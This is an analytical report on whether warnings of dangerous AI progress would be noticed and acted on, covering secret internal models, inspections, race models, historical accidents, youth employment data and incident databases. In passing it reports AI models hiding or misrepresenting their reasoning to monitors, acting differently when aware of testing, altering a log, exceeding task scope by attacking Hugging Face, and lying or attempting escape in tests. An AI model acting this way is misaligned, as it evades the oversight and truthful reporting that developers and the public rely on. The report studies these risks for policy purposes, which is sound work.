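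Financial pressure is the main reason to doubt that a company would keep its progress secret. Ten of the researchers expected it to push companies towards release, and one of them, a startup founder, argued that laboratories have to raise some $20 billion a year by showing investors growing revenue. Developers may also need customers' feedback to train better models. These pressures are strong, but a company can meet them by selling a good product that isn't its best model. One researcher expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models derived from it. Davidson told Transformer that incentives could shift once internal systems were doing most of the research.

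Data centres are hard to hide, since they appear on satellite pictures and use enormous amounts of electricity. But a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs research agents, and a company might have finished building it before the explosion began. How much outsiders can see also depends on whether research needs ever more chips. If it does, they will see the construction, and progress will be slower, but if better software is enough, they may see nothing. This second scenario may not be possible, since Davidson called limited computing power the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who says that gains in efficiency appear to make up a large part of the recent acceleration. If he is right, counting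 chips will miss much of that acceleration.

Employees can also reveal secrets. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and some of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected leaks and boasting to reveal any milestone. This safeguard would weaken as AI took over the work. A small group could direct research that once needed hundreds of people, so fewer people would know how fast it was going. Foreign intelligence agencies would presumably still try to find out, and a government that expected them to succeed would have less to gain from secrecy. But a rival state that learned of the progress might just tell its own laboratories to hurry, and because intelligence agencies don't publish what they learn, the public in both countries would still be unaware of it.

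An employee who raised the alarm might not be believed. AI companies have made so many bold claims that "our AI is massively speeding up research" sounds like advertising, and nobody outside could check it without documents. The Axios report is a partial test of this. A number of employees talked and a major news outlet took them seriously, but they spoke anonymously about models that no reader could examine, and a sceptical minister could reasonably ask for firmer evidence. Reports of actual harm are easier to believe, and by the time of the Axios report unreleased models had already caused some, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

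Complete secrecy therefore seems unlikely while companies need outside money and large staffs. Partial secrecy is much more plausible. The public would know that a company has something better in-house, but not how much better. Companies can reduce that uncertainty by publishing internal data. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories usually treat such data as trade secrets and that no comparable figures are available from the others. OpenAI measured the scores on a private sample of its own code, so outsiders could see the trend but not repeat the test.

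### Fast and faster

Even full disclosure would not help people who cannot judge what is disclosed. Ball compares them to a bystander who sees two sports cars pass and does not realise that the second is close to a world record. He thinks AI already improves too quickly for most people to follow, so automated research could speed up progress dramatically without the public and policymakers really noticing, at least early on. He expects pundits to conclude that research automation was another empty promise.

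Ball's point applies to both orders, since a customer with the latest model can judge speed as poorly as someone who has only read about it. How much the mistake matters depends on the size of the acceleration. Ball cites Dario Amodei's estimate that better methods let individual laboratories get about four times as much out of their computing power each year. Ball thinks automation might double that figure, or raise it by only a fifth if human researchers have already found most of the practical improvements. With a lead of six months, the release gap is the square root of a year's growth, so it would rise from 2 to about 2.8 if the figure doubled and to about 2.2 if it rose by a fifth. Missing a change that small would matter little. Ball considers a tenfold increase unlikely, but it would raise the gap to more than 6.

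He also describes an outcome in which the second car flies, which everybody would notice whatever its speed. Something similar has already happened in mathematics. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, software and a library for checking proofs by computer, said that they had verified the proof. Outsiders could therefore confirm what the model had achieved without ever having used it. The proof was excellent evidence of the model's ability, but it wasn't evidence of whether the model would obey its developers in other work.

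Stephen McAleer, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, expected progress to be harder to track from outside while AI was automating research, then obvious to everyone once automated researchers moved on to the rest of the economy. If he is right, the progress will become visible without anyone having to uncover it, but the point of no return could come before then.

### Why a laboratory may be easier to watch

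The concentration of the most important activity inside a few companies worries Stix and colleagues, but it could also make inspection easier because most of the records would be there too. Evidence about widely used general agents is scattered among millions of users and thousands of firms, each of which sees only a fragment. If the law let them in, a small team of inspectors could read a company's test results, interview its staff and see how much computing power goes to research. None of this would have to be made public, so companies could still protect their trade secrets. Stix and colleagues want companies to tell selected officials about a system's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins, drawing on how governments oversee dangerous pathogens and new chemicals. Nearly all of Field and colleagues' interviewees favoured transparency measures of some kind, although they disagreed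 about setting fixed limits on what AI systems may do.

Inspectors would also face a release gap. If capability doubled every month, a report that took three months to write would describe systems only an eighth as capable as those in use when it arrived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the general problem by imagining the events of the past century at ten times their real speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions would think no faster than before. An annual inspection would therefore be nearly useless, and an inspectorate would need permanent staff on site or at least continuous access to the records.

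A laboratory's employees are already on site, and they are much better judges than Ball's bystander because they know what normal behaviour looks like and can tell a software fault from something more worrying. A claims handler who saw an agent alter a log might take it for a glitch. The employees who spoke to Mills were alarmed by models that no member of the public had used, so in this instance experts gave the warning before release. Their employers did not dismiss the concern. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

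However, even an insider with complete access to a system could misjudge it in a science-first world, because experts may be losing their ability to see what models are doing. Researchers have relied on models that write out their reasoning, which allows a monitor to spot dangerous plans. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models' goals to degrade further as models become more aware of being tested.

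Automated research might make up for some of this by producing evidence of danger itself. The employee who found one altered log in June could have agents repeat the situation thousands of times and work out what triggers the behaviour. A minister would learn more from that result than from an anecdote about a botched insurance payment. The agents in the generality-first year were too poor at research to produce it. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the acceleration it makes possible. Stix and colleagues also warn that a company might unknowingly give its safety research to systems that are themselves scheming. Outsiders would have more reason to trust an experiment if an independent laboratory had repeated it, but the company would have to let the laboratory use the model.

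## Models and historical cases of whether warnings lead to action

Even if an independent laboratory confirmed a danger beyond doubt, the result would make no difference unless somebody acted on it. A 2026 essay counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows, and lists eight conditions for success. The event must be likely to happen, and must come early enough for people to prevent something worse. It should affect people viscerally, and it should be sudden, so that they all notice at once. It should also be unexpected, because people rarely change their minds over something they had already predicted. They must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly. They must then turn against further AI development, since a disaster could also persuade them to build better AI for defence. Finally, somebody must have a workable policy ready.

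The essay applies these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that an adequate response may never come. It doesn't grade the four events below, so the grades are this report's own, and a reader could reasonably change several of them. In the laboratory accident, an agent under test damages somebody else's computers.

| Condition | Mass job loss | Harm to consumers | Laboratory accident | Silent acceleration of research |
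|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |
| Timely | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Fail |
| Sudden | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Unexpected | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Backlash | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain | Fail |
| Response available | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |

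Harm to consumers is the most likely to lead to action, mostly because it is easy to see and courts already know how to handle faulty products. But a lawsuit would do nothing about much stronger systems. Job loss would make people angry, but it would probably happen one employer at a time, after years of predictions. The laboratory accident is sudden, but the developer holds the records that show what happened. A silent acceleration is the least likely to lead to action, and news of it might even encourage investors and rival governments to speed up.

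The conditions describe action driven by public alarm. Experts sometimes act before any harm occurs, as biologists did in the 1970s, so an event that meets few of the conditions could still lead to new rules.

### Habituation

Neither of the two public-facing events in the table is sudden, so people are prone to habituation, losing their alarm as harm grows in small steps and each step comes to seem normal. If people react only when an incident is at least twice as bad as the last one they got used to, and each incident is 50% worse than the one before, they never react. After seventeen steps, the harm is nearly a thousand times what it was at the start.

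Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people are already ignoring warnings. Around 2010, they recall, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and in their view the world has paid little attention. The incidents were rare, happened in contrived settings, or looked like role-play. They expect people to dismiss a slightly more determined attempt as old news too, until one succeeds.

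Habituation is probably a greater danger in a generality-first ordering, because frequent releases show the public many small advances, which are easier to ignore than the few large ones that follow long gaps between releases. In a science-first ordering, the laboratory's own staff are the people most likely to get used to the danger. Something similar happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several earlier flights, but managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk because those flights had returned safely.

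Repetition doesn't always dull people's reactions, however. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a study of how COVID-19 affected American politics, cites research finding that a single disaster tends not to open the way for new policy, while experience of several can. It also notes that milestones such as 100,000 deaths seemed to get more attention during the pandemic than individual cases. A public count of AI incidents might therefore counteract habituation, if somebody kept it and developers reported to it.

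### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

Governments and companies could take a warning entirely seriously and still press on because they feared a rival more. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, which could be states or companies, to deploy artificial general intelligence. The leader deploys first, at a cost of *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

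leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player prefers to go first when the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. The player deploys once

*V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and *D* has vanished. The intuition is that a player who holds back suffers the same disaster if the rival's system fails, so holding back buys no protection.

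In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing. A warning shot then convinces everyone that a disaster would cost each player 200 instead of 100.

| Value of *V* above which… | Before the warning (*D* = 100) | After the warning (*D* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| a player deploys to avoid coming second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| a player does so believing that its rival's system is only 76% likely to be safe | 7.5 | 2.5 |
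| deployment is worth the risk to the leader | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| deployment is worth the risk to both players together | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Before the warning, a player would deploy at any value between 12.5 and 37.5, even though it expected to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and the warning extends it to 62.5. The second row is worse because a player that thinks its own system is slightly safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster. A frightening event could therefore lead the people most worried by it to deploy sooner.

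Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back. The harm from a nuclear war therefore counts only against attacking, so the worse the war would be, the less attractive it is to attack.

The result depends on several strong assumptions, the most important being that somebody will deploy. Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that both players wait. Tan also assumes that a disaster would hurt both players equally and is equally likely whoever causes it. If an accident mainly harmed the company or country responsible, that harm would no longer cancel out of the comparison. Finally, the winner must take nearly all the value. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value would raise the threshold for deploying from 12.5 to 62.5, which is the best threshold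 for the two players jointly.

Tan's conclusion that a warning shot alone will not change the race is stronger than the model supports. The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters because π remains in the formula. If the warning persuaded both players that their systems were only 40% likely to be safe, the threshold would double to 25. An altered log in a laboratory is mainly evidence about this probability, since it suggests that a system is less trustworthy than its developers thought. It might still have no effect if the prize were far larger than 25.

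Even on Tan's account, a warning could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make each developer deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate, or they could require the winner to share its gains. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice one player's loss from the disaster. Nobody could pay that if the disaster were global, as Tan admits, but a smaller deposit would still help.

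### Trust and transparency between rivals

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can both hold back, unlike the players in Tan's model. Each firm develops a technology until it decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but a firm that stops can keep selling what it has already built. Stopping makes sense when the risk of going further exceeds the rate at which going further would raise profits, as long as the rival stops too.

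If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they never go beyond that point. A firm that reaches it knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too. A warning that raised both firms' estimate of the risk would make them stop earlier. This is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion, mainly because a firm's restraint can now change what its rival does.

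The good outcome is less certain if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if they distrust each other. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, in a setting where the risk already outweighs the extra profit. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

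Greater transparency can make matters worse before it makes them better. At intermediate trust, faster detection means a firm loses less by continuing until it has seen its rival stop. If both firms do this, neither stops first. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, takes the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 468* as support for sharing information between companies and verifying it, much as countries have done in nuclear arms control. That is a fair reading of the result when detection is fast. But a government that could get only late and patchy reports from its AI companies shouldn't assume that those reports would calm a race better than no reports at all.

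A second model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the current debate over slowing AI down. Firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk depends on how far the best system has got ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing, where firms hold back so that safety can keep up, is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep level with safety. If the risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, the two firms together do better by pacing once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. The risk may have to be higher before they can rely on each other to pace, because a firm that breaks away also takes business from its rival.

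In this model, a convincing warning could lead two racing firms to show restraint without any new law, but this is less likely if their best systems are hidden. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a new capability becomes visible only when it is deployed, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. A science-first ordering could therefore make a warning harder to act on as well as harder to see.

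All three models are theoretical, with two players and no data. Their conclusions about warnings differ largely because their assumptions differ about whether a player would show restraint if its rival did. Whether AI companies would do so is still an open question.

### Whether a warning shot will come at all

These models and cases are relevant only if a warning shot occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one may come but advise against counting on it. They argue that an AI system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster that people survived would probably involve a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

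They also doubt that developers could learn much from an accident. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could work out the probable causes and redesign it. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

Critics of this pessimism think it relies too much on the assumption of a single, patient AI system that hides its intentions until it is sure to win. Developers retrain and replace their models every few months. A system that expected to lose its goals in the next update might act while it was still weak enough to fail. AI abilities are also very uneven, so a system could be very good at breaking into computers but very bad at judging how people would react. If progress slowed for a few years, such failures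 would have more time to occur.

The critics gained some evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and people were still able to contain them. Clark stresses that the agents had not decided to betray anyone. They kept doing whatever helped with their task and ended up far outside what people had intended. The attack was the kind of warning shot that the strongest pessimists thought might never come, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's other worry, that people will respond badly.

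Some researchers deliberately make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and experts still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to stop the riskiest work, yet in August 2025 that work was continuing in most of the world with few restrictions. DeLeo and colleagues found a similar lack of preventive action in Congress. It passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and the autumn of 2020, including one worth $2 trillion. The laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, but none tried to prevent another pandemic. The study ended during the emergency, so it could not show what Congress would do afterwards.

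### Four warnings outside AI

Two accidents happened five days apart in the spring of 1979. In the first, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Reporters had the story that morning. Very little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on health. President Carter nevertheless appointed a commission within two weeks. By the end of the year the industry had set up its own inspection body, and in August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued much stricter rules on emergency planning.

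On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Reports of an accident reached the Western press within a year, and the American government raised the matter publicly in 1980, but no outsider could check what had happened. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson could then interview the victims' families, and in 1994 it showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. A treaty banning biological weapons had been in force since 1975, but it had no system of inspection, and the secret Soviet weapons programme continued long after the accident.

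In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same type of valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted clearer instructions for operators, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

Harm from a widely used product can still take years to discover, as it did with thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. A West German company began selling it in October 1957. The drug severely harmed unborn children, many of whom were born with missing or shortened limbs. These defects were normally so rare that doctors noticed the increase, but the cause was hard to identify because a mother might have taken only a few tablets, months before the birth. The German doctor Widukind Lenz identified the drug as the likely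 cause in November 1961, and the company withdrew it later that month. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children around the world.

The United States had largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. It was still among the first countries to change its law. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told the public about Kelsey and the disaster she had prevented. Less than three months later, President Kennedy signed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, even though thalidomide did work as a sedative and the public was alarmed about its safety. Congress had used that alarm to pass a bill that began with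 concern about prices. West Germany, where the harm was far greater, did not adopt a comprehensive system of drug approval until 1976.

In the fourth case, scientists warned of a danger before anyone was hurt. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. Researchers published their concerns about such work in September 1973, and in July 1974 Berg and others called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with journalists present, and agreed on precautions that varied with the risk. The National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

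| Case | Start of the harm or concern | Public knowledge | Rule change | From start to public knowledge | From public knowledge to rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | October 1957 | November 1961 | October 1962 (US) | 49 months | 11 months |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | March 1979 | August 1980 | Less than a day | 17 months |
| Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | Rumours within a year, confirmed May 1992 | April 1992, a decree ending the weapons programme | 13 years to confirmation | None after confirmation |
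| Asilomar | 1971 | September 1973 | June 1976 | About 2 years | 33 months |

The biologists' pause began long before the official guidelines, so the last figure understates how quickly they acted. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because hardly any industry stood to lose money, the experiments were new, and most of the researchers depended on a funding agency that could enforce the guidelines through its grants. Even so, the agreement covered only those willing to keep it. In the same years the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme and starting to use the new genetics in it. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this situation, in which nobody can see a rival's progress, is the hardest to manage.

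### Why some events change the rules

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984. He thought that policy changes when people notice a problem, somebody has already prepared a solution, and the political mood favours it. A disaster can meet the first of these conditions very quickly.

Thomas Birkland defined the idea more precisely. According to DeLeo and colleagues, his definition covers sudden, fairly rare events that harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will get. In *After Disaster*, he compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and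 finds successes and failures among them.

Three Mile Island fits the definition almost perfectly. Sverdlovsk was sudden, deadly and confined to one city, but it fails the requirement of simultaneous knowledge because the authorities knew about it years before the public could be sure. An accident inside an AI company is also most likely to fail this requirement. The company would learn first and have time to prepare its own account, so the public would hear about the accident together with an explanation of why it is under control.

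Whether a warning leads to action also depends on who is ready to use it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. By 1979 the United States had an organised movement against nuclear power, which could turn the Three Mile Island accident into a lasting argument. Soviet citizens were not free to organise in this way. Kefauver's bill was similarly ready to be used after thalidomide. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Attention may achieve very little where the opposing sides are evenly matched. School shootings in the United States, for example, dominate the news but seldom change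 the law.

Problems that build slowly can also lead to action, though less visibly. DeLeo and colleagues sort events by how quickly the signs build up and how long the effects last. Avian influenza worried health officials for several years without becoming a pandemic, and American policymakers used the time to revise emergency arrangements and vaccine liability law. Gradual job loss or a steady rise in research automation could give governments the same opportunity. Asilomar probably fits this pattern better than that of a focusing event, because the biologists acted on a possible danger when nobody had been hurt.

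Four famous cases can illustrate these ideas but cannot test them, because people remember these cases partly for the dramatic events that followed. A fair test would have to include the many forgotten warnings. Other differences also complicate the comparison between public use and closed laboratories. Sverdlovsk was a military site in a dictatorship that was breaking a treaty, so secrecy about the laboratory is only one possible reason for the long silence. The laboratories behind Asilomar belonged mostly to universities, where scientists expected to publish their work. An AI company is more secretive than those universities but much easier to investigate than a Soviet weapons laboratory, so neither case is a close guide to how it would behave.

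The technologies also changed little between warning and response, which may not be true of AI. The reactors that American regulators dealt with in August 1980 were largely the ones that had been running in March 1979. If AI capability doubled every four months, a response that took the same seventeen months would apply to systems about nineteen times as capable as those that caused the alarm.

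## What products in wide use have shown: job data and records of harm

ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now use it or a similar product every week. If general agents and chatbots give early warning by being visible, four years of wide use should already have produced some warning signs. Outsiders have learned most about the jobs of young workers and the harm that chatbots and other AI systems do to people.

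### A gap among young workers

The most closely watched job figures come from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, divided the ranking into five groups, and compared workers of different ages.

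The sample showed no sign of mass job loss. Employment grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

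Several details are consistent with AI being responsible. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly have Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, do tasks for them, and there is no similar decline where they mostly use it for help with tasks. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, though a slump across the whole occupation would probably have affected them too. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

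Their own checks show why they are cautious. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | Yes |
| Working from home | 15 | Yes |
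| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | Barely |
| All three | 8 | No |

Adjusting for education lowers the estimates most, but we cannot tell from the payroll data whether that adjustment is right. The pandemic may have left graduates with weaker skills, so that employers hired fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, the smaller figures are closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that a degree certifies, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figures are better.

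ADP's customers are not typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points were within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The 19% figure is therefore probably a better guide to those industries than to the whole economy.

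### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have been too quick to blame AI. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning from colleagues, so a firm may prefer to hire somebody experienced. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI could therefore easily mistake the effects of remote work for the effects of AI.

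Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI alone, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations much more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. They found about the same fall when they considered remote work alone. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and they often could not distinguish it from zero. They also found that employers that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors.

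The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, so chatbots cannot explain that part of the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to both points. They repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could on the payroll data, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls. On timing, they argue that the early decline was the end of a pandemic boom. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then lost that gain by late 2022. It then fell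 another 17 points, which a return to normal would not explain.

Other evidence is mixed. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 21,000 firms, which found that entry-level employment at the firms that spent most on AI grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This might be because AI helps firms grow, or just because growing firms can afford more of it.

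Graduate unemployment figures are no clearer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment has risen over three years for both young graduates and young people without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so the institute doubts that AI is driving the weakness. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that graduates were losing ground to other workers for years before most firms used AI. Neither point rules out an effect on hiring in particular occupations. A young person who cannot get a job in software may take one in a shop, and would then not be counted as unemployed.

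Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside the AI companies, and anyone can read it. The cause is still disputed because payrolls show how many people a firm employs, but usually nobody records why a manager never advertised a job. AI and remote work also reached the same offices within about three years of each other. Economists would like to compare similar firms with and without AI, but they cannot match ADP's payrolls to records of AI use because ADP removes the firms' names. Other researchers can download results by occupation, but the raw payrolls are confidential and cannot be reanalyzed without ADP's agreement. Fifteen months after the first version of the Stanford study, a minister who wanted to close the gap would still not know whether to focus on AI or remote work.

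Even estimates of how many firms use AI depend on the wording of the survey question. A US Census Bureau survey, which Employ America cites, put the share at 3.7% in September 2023. The bureau then asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and a manager whose staff used it only for marketing or accounts could reasonably answer no. Late in 2025 the bureau began to ask about any business function, and the share jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 18%. It reached 22% on the new wording about eight months later, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). On a chart of the whole series, the change of wording would look like the sharpest rise in AI adoption. The survey also reveals little about what firms do with AI, since it counts a company that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one whose agents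 settle claims.

A government cannot tell from the lack of broad job loss whether automated research or general agents will come first. Employment would be fairly steady early on if general agents came first, and it might stay steady for much longer if automated research did.

### How outsiders count harms

AI is usually easier to link to an injury than to a job that nobody advertised, because an injury involves a particular product and a particular victim. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of AI incidents, was inspired by the accident databases that helped make commercial flying safer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors review it and group it with other reports of the same event. The event must involve an alleged harm, or a near miss, in which AI played some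 part. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

The database's editors mostly have to rely on press reports, which rarely contain enough detail for an engineer to work out what went wrong, whereas aviation investigators can recover a flight recorder and interview the crew. Press coverage also favours famous victims and well-known companies, and minor cases often go unreported. Reporters may stop covering a type of harm once it is common, so the count could level off while the harm continued. An event known only inside a company, like the altered log in the fictional laboratory, will not appear in the database unless somebody leaks it.

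It is therefore risky to read the number of incidents as a measure of danger. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify three influences on the count, which one can write as

reported incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot becomes half as likely to harm someone in any one conversation, while people use it three times as much and journalists become twice as likely to report a case. Reports would triple even though each conversation was safer. To correct for this, a researcher needs to know how much people use the product, and usually only the company has that figure.

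Abraham and her co-authors sort each type of incident into one of six phases, a method they borrow from epidemiologists, who often have to advise governments before they have reliable case counts. In the first three phases, a harm has no recorded cases, occurs rarely, or is expanding rapidly without effective controls. In the next two, it is endemic, meaning a routine feature of the technology, first without effective controls and then with them. In the last, it is rare because the controls work. Each phase calls for a different response, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits.

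The researchers tried the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and the distance driven. These reports gave them an independent check on the database, which contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. More than half the months had no incidents, and incidents took an average of 170 days to be added. The researchers concluded that statistical models could not reliably identify the phase from press reports, and that a panel of experts should decide, using the models as an aid. For deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI, nobody records how much people use the tools, so the researchers estimated it from the popularity of eight pieces of software on a website for programmers.

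Demand for such judgements is already strong. An informal blog post from the incident database called deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Officials who want a quick answer may not notice how little data supports it.

Tracing a harm to a company does not guarantee that the company will respond. Richards and colleagues found only 48 incidents, about 5% of the total, for which the database's editors had tagged a public acknowledgement. The editors started tagging responses only in 2023 and may have missed some, so the 5% is less informative than the differences between types of case. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response. The strongest demands for new laws came from cases in which nobody knew who was responsible, mostly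 deepfakes. There was also tentative evidence that organisations received fuller responses than individual users when they were the victims.

### Psychological harm among chatbot users

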